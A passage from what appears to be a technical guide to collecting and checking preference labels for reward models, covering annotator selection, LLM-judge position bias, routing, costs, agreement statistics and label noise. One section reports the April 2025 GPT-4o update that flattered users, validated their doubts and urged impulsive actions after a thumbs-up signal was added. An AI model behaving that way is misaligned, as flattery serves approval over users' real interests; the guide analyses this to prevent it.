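| 0.3 | Annotators chose the shorter of two tax answers they could not follow | "Cannot judge" becomes a separate flag |
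| 0.4 | The remaining splits were slips or differences in taste | None, and the text becomes version 1.0 |

The guidelines should stay short enough for annotators to keep in mind. When annotators disagree about one unusual prompt, adding a worked example is often better than adding a rule.

The team stores the guidelines' version number with every label. Suppose it finds a fault after 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs have been labelled and reverses one rule in version 1.1. If the rule applies to 4% of pairs, 120 of them will be labelled under the old version and 280 under the new one. Even if annotators follow the rules perfectly, 30% of the labels on that question will contradict the other 70%, and the reward gap will settle around ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, when it should be wide. Relabelling the 120 old pairs removes the contradiction for little more than 1% of the cost of the whole set, provided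 the team can find them. The version number narrows the search to the first 3,000 pairs, and topic tags and written reasons help locate the affected ones.

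## Choosing annotators and running the labelling

Two people can follow the same guidelines and still give different labels because they notice different things, and the reward model learns only from the errors that its annotators notice. For example, a crowd worker told to check the facts first may miss an error in an answer about tax that an accountant would spot.

### Six sources of labels

| Source | Good at | Error it tends to put into the reward |
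|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Everyday questions, speed, a range of tastes | Faults late in a long answer cost nothing |
| Trained staff | Applying detailed guidelines consistently | A small group's habits count as general preference |
| Domain experts | Errors that only a specialist would see | Specialist taste, such as more caveats than users want |
| Product users | Showing what people need from the product | Agreement and flattery score too high |
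| LLM judges | Large numbers of cheap labels, and checking facts or code with tools | A familiar style scores high, and mistakes that models share look correct |
| Mixtures | Using each source where it is strongest | The sources' standards conflict |

The entries on staff, experts and mixtures are predictions, while the other three have some evidence behind them.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how crowd workers read by blurring the text on the screen, so that workers had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The study recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and collected three labels for each of 1,000 pairs. Workers skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier parts. They reread something in 54% of trials, and rereading was associated with higher agreement between workers. In one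 published example, a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and the worker chose an answer claiming that mayonnaise is used as a weapon.

If annotators miss an error in the last paragraph, the label rewards the answer for its good opening. Lambert lists a similar problem, prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer influences the choice too much. A policy trained on such labels could learn to write strong openings and careless endings.

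Trained staff can learn to read responses to the end, but each has far more influence on the data than a crowd worker. In the Prolific study, one worker supplied 10 of about 3,000 labels, or 0.3%. If the hypothetical team hires 15 people, each will supply nearly 7%, so one person's dislike of bullet points could affect the reward.

Experts are worth paying for when other annotators cannot tell which of two answers is better. Liu and colleagues had many such pairs and used LLMs with search tools on them to avoid paying specialists. The invented team can find these pairs by the "cannot judge" flag.

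### Product users and the GPT-4o update

Users know what they wanted from an answer, and their feedback costs almost nothing. But a user who clicks thumbs-up has seen only one answer and usually hasn't acted on it yet, so the click may reflect how pleasant the answer was to read rather than whether it was correct.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

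OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

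A secondary signal can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, an honest answer gets 2.0 from the main reward model and 0.2 from a model of user approval, while a flattering answer gets 1.4 and 1.5. On the main signal alone, the honest answer leads by 0.6. If the team adds the approval score at half weight, the honest answer totals 2.10 and the flattering one 2.15, so reinforcement learning starts to favour flattery even though the main reward model hasn't changed.

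OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

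This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the clicks. The episode is still a good reason for the invented team to keep thumbs-up clicks out of its preference pairs. Thumbs-down clicks usually mean that something went wrong, so the team can collect those prompts, sample new answers to them and have its annotators compare the answers in pairs.

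### Order effects in LLM judges

An LLM judge's choice can depend on which of the two answers comes first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term for this to the Bradley-Terry model. They work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of preferring A divided by the probability of preferring B:

log-odds of preferring A = quality gap + *b*, when A comes first

log-odds of preferring A = quality gap − *b*, when A comes second

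The quality gap is the difference between the judge's underlying scores for the two answers. The judge leans towards the first answer if *b* is positive and the second if it is negative.

Suppose the quality gap is 0.5 in A's favour and *b* is −2. The judge then prefers A 18% of the time when A comes first and 92% of the time when it comes second. The corresponding log-odds are −1.5 and 2.5, which average to the true gap of 0.5. Averaging the percentages instead gives 55%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.21. A reward model trained on all the verdicts from both orders will therefore score A higher, but by less than half the true gap.

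Order effects vary a lot between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and showed them each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the opposite lean for GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. The sample is small, but the contradiction suggests that the lean depends on the task or the prompt's wording as well as the model. The team therefore has to measure the lean on its own pairs with its own prompt.

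A common way to reduce order effects is to ask the judge twice with the answers swapped and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer both times. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order effects are strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This filter therefore discards mostly pairs of similar quality, which are particularly needed to train a reward model for best-of-N. People could label those pairs instead.

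Display order does the most damage when it matches the source of the answers. If the team always shows the policy's answer first and another model's answer second, a judge biased towards the second answer will favour the other model. The reward model can then learn to treat that model's style as a sign of quality. If the order is random, the judge's bias acts as noise, because the order isn't part of the reward model's input, and this noise shrinks the gaps between the reward model's scores.

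### Familiar style and shared blind spots

LLM judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews studies of this preference, including one suggesting that it extends to any text that is predictable to the judge. Such a judge rewards familiar wording even when the content is no better. Other studies in the review found that judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) notes that a judge may favour closely related models, so the invented team should avoid a judge from the same family as any model that wrote the answers. The paper also finds that the order of the criteria in a judge's instructions affects the scores, which is a reason to shuffle them between calls.

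Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three judges, each wrong on 20% of pairs, is wrong on 10.4% if their errors are independent, but still on 20% if they are all wrong on the same pairs. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges and warn that judges can still differ systematically from people after correcting for the order of the responses. Their method separates the preferences the judges share from those on which they differ. Adding more judges averages out the differences but not the shared preferences, and only human labels can show where those are wrong.

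High agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) built preference pairs about criminal law from the labels of one LLM, GPT-OSS-120B. When the pairs were rebuilt from other judges' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. The labels don't depend much on the choice of judge, but this result doesn't measure how often a lawyer would agree with them, although the judges did have reference answers to compare with.

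### What people add to LLM labels

Liu and colleagues compared ways of curating public preference pairs, that is, deciding which existing labels to trust. They started from a reward model trained on a filtered set and added more pairs. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when LLMs alone curated the additions, which may be chance, and by 2.3 points when people did. Adding similar pairs with human labels to the LLMs' prompts gained 0.9 points over plain LLM labelling.

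That comparison covers only the first of the project's eight rounds of curation. In a longer test without human guidance, the score was still only 74.2 after eight rounds. With human guidance it reached 79.0, and it reached 83.0 when the researchers also added back discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

They also relabelled their gold set in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

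| How the new labels were made | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The test is biased towards combining people and LLMs, so the last row is weaker evidence for the combination than it looks. The annotators who made the gold labels had used LLMs and search engines, so a method that also combines people and LLMs will tend to reproduce their choices, including their mistakes. The examples used in the last row also came from the gold set, so they showed the LLMs what those annotators preferred. The gap between people and LLMs working alone, 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones, is easier to trust because both contributed to the gold labels.

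The judges in these experiments are now dated. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the full collection. They already found LLMs more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, and a current model with search may well do better on objective pairs. A stronger model has less of an advantage on subjective pairs, where the label should record what people prefer.

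### Deciding which pairs need a person

Routing sends each pair to a person or a model, depending on who is likely to label it well. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this with the reward model itself:

1. An LLM labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They sort the pairs by reward gap, counting the LLM's choice as the chosen answer.
3. Pairs with a wide positive gap keep the LLM's label.
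4. Pairs with the most negative gaps get the opposite label without human review, because the reward model strongly contradicts the LLM.
5. People label the pairs next to those, where the LLM is often wrong but the reward model is less certain.
6. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the LLM labels they trust most, and repeat the process.

On two public datasets, Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work. The method works well when a reward model trained on the LLM's other labels can pick out its errors as unusual, but it is weaker against systematic errors. If the LLM nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns the same preference and gives those pairs wide positive gaps, so they never reach a person. A team that uses routing should therefore also give people a random sample of the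 pairs that the LLM labelled alone, perhaps one in ten.

Another way to choose pairs for people to label is to pick those on which LLMs disagree, though this also misses pairs where the LLMs make the same mistake. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement to choose cases for experts to review when revising an annotation codebook, the equivalent of the guidelines. A few hours of expert work produced a better codebook than one that experts had developed over months.

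When a team has both kinds of label, it also has to decide how much each should count. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a weight for the human labels in each training update, assuming that LLM labels are plentiful:

weight on human labels = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

*B* measures how far the LLM's labels bias the update, *S* measures the noise from human labels that the LLM's labels cannot explain, and *n* is the number of human-labelled examples in the update. For example, with *B*² = 0.01, *S* = 1 and *n* = 100, the weight is 0.5. Doubling *B* raises it to 0.8, and using 1,000 human labels with the original *B* raises it to 0.91. LLM labels are most useful when human labels are scarce and the LLM's bias is small.

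Routing saves the invented team very little on 10,000 pairs. In a budget example, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an LLM label. At those prices, giving an LLM half of the 8,000 pairs that need only one label would save $1,800. The team should have people label everything that a program cannot check, and consider routing if it later expands to 100,000 pairs. An LLM can still do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues had LLMs check the answers in objective pairs before annotators read them and made the final choice. Annotators may start to accept the LLM's verdict without thinking, so the team should hide it until they have made a first choice.

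### Testing and calibrating the annotators

The team first needs a gold set of labelled pairs for testing annotators. Two members label 250 pairs separately, look up the facts, and keep 200 on which they agree and can give a reason for their choice. Each of these pairs should have a defensible right answer, because a test that includes matters of taste selects annotators who share the team's taste. The team keeps the gold set out of the training data.

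The qualification test uses 40 of the gold pairs, and the pass mark is 32. Someone who labels 85% of such pairs correctly on average has an 86% chance of passing, and someone who gets 70% right has an 11% chance. With only 10 pairs and a pass mark of 8, the weaker candidate would pass 38% of the time. In the Prolific study, de Langis and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on the site and gave them a tutorial with two examples and two practice items. An approval rating shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but not that the person can compare answers well.

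The 15 people who pass then independently label the same calibration batch of 60 new pairs. They go through the disagreements with the team and learn how version 1.0 of the guidelines applies. If one person differs from the other 14 on refusals, that person needs more training. If the group splits in half, the guidelines probably need another revision.

### Checking quality while the work goes on

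The labelling software should randomise which answer appears on the left each time it shows a pair, and store the position with the label. Over a week of about 155 labels, an annotator who doesn't favour either side will choose the left answer about half the time, give or take 4 percentage points. A share above 60% is worth discussing with the annotator.

To check whether annotators stay accurate, the team mixes in 700 hidden gold items, equal to 5% of the main workload. Each annotator sees about 47 over six weeks, or eight a week, which is too few to judge anyone on a single week. An annotator with a true accuracy of 85% will get five or fewer right in about one week in ten, so among 15 such annotators, one or two will score that low in a typical week by chance. The team should combine several weeks of results before removing anyone. It should also recheck any gold label an annotator disputes,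 since some gold labels will be wrong.

Repeated items test whether annotators are consistent. The software shows 280 pairs to the same annotator again at least a week later, with the answers in swapped positions. Someone who often changes their choice may be guessing or tend to pick the answer in a particular position.

The team should choose the 2,000 response pairs that get three labels at random, rather than picking ones that look difficult, so that agreement on them represents the whole set. It should also vary which annotators label the same response pairs. There are 105 ways to choose two of the fifteen annotators, and each response pair with three labels gives three comparisons between annotators. Spread evenly, the 6,000 comparisons give any two annotators about 57 response pairs in common. With fixed groups of three, the team could not tell if one group had started to label differently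 from the others.

Every week, the team reviews these figures along with time per pair, the three flags and a sample of written reasons. De Langis and colleagues found that long reading times went with lower agreement, apparently because the annotators were unsure, so slow work isn't necessarily careful. Very fast work on long answers is more worrying. The review should end with a short message to all annotators about any rule that caused trouble that week.

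### Pay and working conditions

Paying annotators by the label rewards them for reading less, which harms the reward model. Standard reward-model training assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this assumption as something to test and examines how to motivate annotators to meet it. If careful annotators would prefer one answer 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are random clicks, the share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.52.

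Hourly pay removes much of that incentive. The workers on Prolific received $3 for the tutorial and ten pairs, which averaged 300 to 350 words each. Reading about 3,250 words at a typical 240 words a minute takes nearly 14 minutes, and the tutorial, the decisions and the mouse-controlled text add to that. If the whole session took 20 minutes, the pay was $9 an hour. Liu and colleagues report costs of up to $0.70 a pair and times of up to five minutes. At both maximums, that comes to $8.40 an hour.

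The invented team pays $15 an hour, including for the qualification test and the calibration meeting. Some of its 1,000 refusal pairs will contain disturbing requests, so the team should tell annotators this before they accept the work, let them skip such pairs without losing pay, and limit how many they see in a day. The team should also record who its annotators are, to the extent that they consent. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce most preference data for popular models, and that little is known about how their workplace affects the labels.

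### What the labelling costs

The invented team collects one label on each of 8,000 pairs and three on each of another 2,000, for a total of 14,000 labels. Liu and colleagues estimate their labelling cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. At that rate, the invented team's labels would cost $1,400 to $9,800. If 25 people take the qualification test, the tests add about a fifth to that.

| Work | Labels | At $0.10 | At $0.70 |
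|---|---|---|---|
| Main labelling | 14,000 | $1,400 | $9,800 |
| Qualification, 25 people with 40 pairs each | 1,000 | $100 | $700 |
| Calibration, 15 people with 60 pairs each | 900 | $90 | $630 |
| Hidden gold items | 700 | $70 | $490 |
| Repeated items | 280 | $28 | $196 |
| Total | 16,880 | $1,688 | $11,816 |

If a program labels the 1,500 checkable pairs, the main labelling shrinks by at least 1,500 labels. But the rates may be too low. At $15 an hour and three minutes a pair, a label costs $0.75, and the whole table comes to 844 hours and $12,660. The Skywork project's own researchers also labelled pairs, without extra pay. These figures exclude software, the team's time and the cost of generating answers.

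Hiring experts quickly raises the cost of labelling. If a tax adviser charges $80 an hour and needs ten minutes per pair, each label costs $13.33, and 500 labels cost about $6,700. That is more than half of what the hypothetical team pays for all its other labels.

Vendors charge for recruiting, training and managing annotators as well as for their time, and demand for good annotators exceeds supply. The half-million-dollar contract in Lambert's book runs for six weeks, but he doesn't say how many labels it buys, so we can't calculate a price per pair. He says vendors give priority to large or well-known customers and often discount the first batches, and that some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

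### Planning the weeks

The Skywork project had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace, the invented team's main labelling would take five to seven weeks, about as long as the vendor contract.

The early batches of such a contract are mostly used for calibration, and buyers often discard part of them. Lambert writes that buyers hope to see the data improve their model by week four or five. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell whether the data is helping, and may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons between answers from a model it no longer trusts.

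The hypothetical team can plan for this by labelling 1,000 pairs once each in the first week and then collecting about 2,600 labels a week for five weeks. It treats the first 1,000 labels as provisional and keeps enough money to relabel those pairs. It also trains a first reward model after the second week, while most of the budget is unspent.

A team that uses a vendor should book specialist annotators early. Lambert says that work in areas such as mathematics and coding needs to be scheduled weeks ahead, and that postponing a delivery doesn't always work. The contract should state what makes a batch acceptable, who pays for relabelling, and how much notice the team must give to pause. It should also state whether the team may publish the data or a model trained on it, since vendors' standard terms often forbid releasing either.

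## Checking the labels before training

The hypothetical team now has one label on each of 8,000 pairs and three on each of the other 2,000. Some of these labels are mistakes, and others reflect real differences in what people prefer. Bradley-Terry training narrows the reward gap in both cases, so the team has to distinguish them before training starts.

### What inconsistent labels do to the reward

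Suppose 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a reward gap of 2.20 if the labels are faithful. Now suppose a faulty script swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 20% of the records. The share of labels favouring A falls to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the gap falls to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. A still scores higher, but by less than half as much.

Honest disagreement between people also narrows the reward gap. The gap is 0.41 if 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, but it is also 0.41 if everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time. A policy that learns to write answers like A disappoints 40% of its users in the first case and almost none in the second.

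More data can compensate for random errors. Flipping a share *f* of the labels multiplies the strength of a weak preference by 1 − 2*f*, so measuring it equally well takes about 1 / (1 − 2*f*)² times as many labels. At *f* = 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many. Aouad and colleagues tested a noisy version of their 300,000 comparisons, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Reward model quality still grew along the same slow curve, although they suspect that it takes more comparisons for the curve to become clear.

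Real errors are less evenly spread than that. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%, and argues that it is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of what it counts as noise may be honest disagreement between annotators.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion reached that point at 33%. The formula above gives 19% for a pair that 90% of people would decide the same way. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered test accuracy by only 0.9 points, because accuracy depends on which answer scores higher and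 not on the size of the gap. A team that looks only at accuracy will therefore miss a good deal of label noise.

Which pairs are mislabeled also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. These were small models, and the "clean" HH-RLHF labels are noisy, so the exact percentages won't carry over to an 8-billion-parameter model. But annotators find close pairs hardest to label, and a team building a reward model for best-of-N needs many of them.

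### Broken records and contradictory copies

The simplest checks use a script to find records with an empty answer, two identical answers, a missing label or text that stops at the length limit. If the generator cut off 3% of answers, about 6% of pairs (1 − 0.97²) contain at least one truncated answer.

How to handle a cut-off answer depends on what the annotator saw. If the annotator read the cut-off text, the label is valid for that text. If the annotator read the whole answer and the training script cut it later, the label may depend on text that the reward model never receives. In that case, the team should raise the token limit for training or drop the pair. Liu and colleagues set their limit at 16,000 tokens, which covered most of their data.

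Swapped labels are harder to find because every record looks normal. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people discovered only by reading the data, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The invented team shows the answers in random order, so a script that mixes up the left and right positions could do similar damage. Someone should compare the stored screen position, the button pressed and the answer marked as chosen in 60 random records. If a bug affects 5% of records, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected record.

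Asking annotators to confirm their choices would not work as well. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between two answers and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The annotators did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and many wrote reasons praising the answer they had rejected.

The next check is for accidental duplicates of a pair with opposite labels. The script should sort the two answers in each record alphabetically before comparing records, or it will miss duplicates with the answers swapped. Opposite labels on the same pair pull the gap between the two answers' rewards towards zero, which is right if people are evenly split but wastes the data if one label was a mistake.

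Some conflicts are normal. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, 80 accidental copies should produce about 22 conflicts. A count of 45 would be far more than chance would explain and would suggest a processing error, so the team should recheck the screen positions. Otherwise, it merges each set of copies into one record that keeps every label, and gets a third label where the first two conflict.

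### How often annotators agree with themselves

The 280 hidden repeats show how consistently each annotator chooses. Suppose 238 of the second labels (85%) match the first. If annotators slip at random with probability *e* each time, the two labels differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this to 0.15 gives *e* ≈ 0.08, so about one label in twelve is a slip.

Each of the 15 annotators has only about 19 repeats, so a single person's rate could easily be 16 points off by chance. The pooled rate is accurate to within about 4 points. The team should use the repeats to find types of question on which all annotators are inconsistent, and look at an individual only when the hidden gold items also suggest a problem. An annotator who remembers their first choice will repeat it, so the true slip rate may be somewhat higher than the measured one.

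Self-agreement also helps explain disagreement between people. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each slips 8% of the time. Their steady opinions must then match on about 83% of pairs, since 0.83 × 0.85 + 0.17 × 0.15 = 0.73, where 0.85 is the chance that both or neither slip. Even if they never slipped, they would disagree on roughly one pair in six, and training them to concentrate better won't remove that disagreement.

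### Agreement between annotators

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. They would agree on some pairs by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 45 | 10 |
| First annotator chose B | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 75 pairs. The first chose A 55% of the time and the second 60%, so two people choosing blindly at those rates would agree with probability

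0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

Cohen's kappa compares two people who labelled the same items. The invented team has 15 annotators who overlap on different pairs, so Krippendorff's alpha suits it better. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. In the example, 115 of the 200 labels are A and 85 are B, so two labels drawn at random differ 49.1% of the time. The observed disagreement is 25%, so alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.491 = 0.49.

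Alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing. It can also weight disagreements by size. If the team codes its four buttons as −2, −1, 1 and 2 and squares the differences, a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" counts four times as much as one between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better".

No single threshold for kappa or alpha fits every task, partly because both depend on how common each label is. Franzone and colleagues had four LLM judges label whether the retrieved documents supported an answer's claims. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but a multi-rater version of kappa was lower than for the other qualities they judged, because 86% of answers were fully supported, which made chance agreement high.

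How the labels are named can change kappa even when the judgements are identical. Suppose two annotators agree on 84% of refusal pairs and each prefers the refusal 90% of the time. If the labels are "refusal" and "other answer", chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.11. If the labels are A and B, assigned to the two answers at random, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from one policy. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. A team that switches to closer pairs will see agreement fall even if its annotators work as well as before. It should therefore compare agreement only within the same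 type of question, pair and label, and read the disagreements if agreement falls there.

### What agreement says about the best possible accuracy

A reward model can't match inconsistent labels perfectly, and pairwise agreement gives a rough limit. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each annotator finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

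*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.73

which gives *a* = 0.84. A reward model that always preferred the better answer would match a single label only 84% of the time.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, labelers might all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Pairwise agreement would still be 73%, but no reward model could then match more than 73% of single labels. The team's triple labels can't distinguish the two cases, since both would produce about 1,190 unanimous pairs and 810 split two to one. The ceiling on matching single labels is therefore between 73% and 84%.

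Majority votes help to narrow the range. A vote of three is more accurate than one person if errors are independent and equally likely on every comparison, but no more accurate if disagreement comes only from coin tosses. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would have raised it to about 78% and coin tosses would have left it unchanged, so the higher ceiling is closer to the truth, at least on that task.

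Ouyang and colleagues reported similar agreement for InstructGPT. Their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling is again between 73% and 84%. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labellers with 69.6%. The first figure might be 11 points below the ceiling or almost at it. Labellers who had taken no screening test and produced no training data agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better selection.

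A score above the ceiling is also a warning sign. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, had five raters per comparison. A typical rater matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, and a model that got every clear case right and guessed on the split ones would score 76.7%. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on that data as suspect, most likely because test data has leaked into training. The invented team should likewise suspect any score above 84% on its single labels.

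### Cycles

If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can fit all three choices, because the differences in reward (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) would all have to be positive but must add up to zero. With one label on each pair, the reward model fits the labels best by giving all three answers the same score.

Most of the invented team's prompts have only two answers and can't produce a cycle, so the team runs the check on 100 prompts with three answers each and has different people label the three pairs. If the answers have a true order and each label is wrong with probability *e*, a cycle appears with probability *e*(1 − *e*). At *e* = 0.16, that is about 13 cycles in 100 prompts, compared with 25 if the labels were coin tosses.

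A count near 25 means labels on such close answers carry little information. If the cycles cluster in one category, annotators may be switching criteria, for example choosing A over B for accuracy and C over A for tone. The team should then clarify the priority rule and have someone rank all three answers together. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the absence of cycles in ranked data doesn't show that annotators are consistent.

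### Drift between batches

Labels can change over a project as annotators tire, form habits or learn new rules. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes monitoring agreement between labellers and researchers throughout the work. The invented team can also track simple shares, such as how often annotators choose the longer answer. Suppose this was 55% in the second week and 60% in the fifth, with 2,600 labels each week. The standard error of the difference is

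√(2 × 0.575 × 0.425 / 2,600) = 0.014

so the rise is 3.6 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

The answers may have changed rather than the annotators. If the team began sampling from a newer policy in week four, longer answers might now be better. To check, the team can mix 100 pairs from week two into week five's work and have them labelled again. If the new labels on the old pairs also favour longer answers, the annotators have drifted, and the team should talk to them and relabel the affected weeks. If not, the prompts or answers have changed and the labels can stay. With six batches and a dozen measures, a few differences of two standard errors will appear by chance, so three standard errors is a better threshold for investigating.

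### Length and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the labels but isn't what the team wants to reward. The most common one is length. The team can test for this by always picking the longer answer and counting how often that matches the label. If it matches 62% of the time and the finished reward model reaches 72%, everything else the model learned adds at most 10 percentage points of accuracy over length alone.

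Choosing the longer answer in 62% of pairs isn't necessarily a fault, since longer answers are sometimes more complete. The team can check for bias with the hidden gold pairs, whose better answers it has already verified. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 54% of gold pairs, but annotators choose the longer one in 62% of them. The extra 8 points come from the annotators' preference for length. If the two figures match, length correlates with quality in this data, and the remedy is to add pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

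The same test works for lists, headings, opening compliments, screen position and the model that wrote the answer. A small logistic regression on all these features shows how well someone could predict the labels without reading the answers. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of HelpSteer2-Preference tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order would have ruled out the latter explanation.

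Label noise makes a reward model more likely to rely on shortcuts such as answer length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Swapping half the labels left no information in them, and the model's scores then depended more on length instead of becoming random.

If the longer answer wins 6,200 pairs and the shorter wins 3,800, balancing the data by deletion discards 2,400 labelled pairs. Weighting the two groups by 0.81 and 1.32 achieves the same balance and keeps every pair. Either method also removes any legitimate advantage of longer answers, so the team should correct only the part of the imbalance that the gold items show to be bias. Style tests on the trained model will later show whether it learned a shortcut.

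### Keeping each prompt on one side of the split

Picking test pairs at random leaves many of them sharing a prompt with a training pair, which inflates the test score. Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs, two from each of 5,000 prompts, and picks 1,000 at random for testing. For about 900 of those test pairs, the other pair from the same prompt would be in the training set.

The team should first divide the prompts between the training and test sets, treating close paraphrases as one prompt, and then put each pair in the same set as its prompt. No prompt should appear in both sets. If any does, the team has to split again and retrain, because no correction to the old test score is reliable. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user, so that no user had prompts in both sets. This helps because people often send variations of the same request.

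Related pairs also cause problems within the training set. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by putting all comparisons for a prompt into the same training update.

### Telling mistakes from differences of view

The checks so far show how much annotators disagree, but what the team should do about it depends on why they disagree. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate errors caused by things like careless work, misread instructions or a faulty interface from variation that reflects ambiguous tasks and different values. They argue that nobody should try to eliminate this variation. Better training and clearer rules reduce the errors.

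In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. For HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer2-Preference, they used 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including those NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

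They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
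| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

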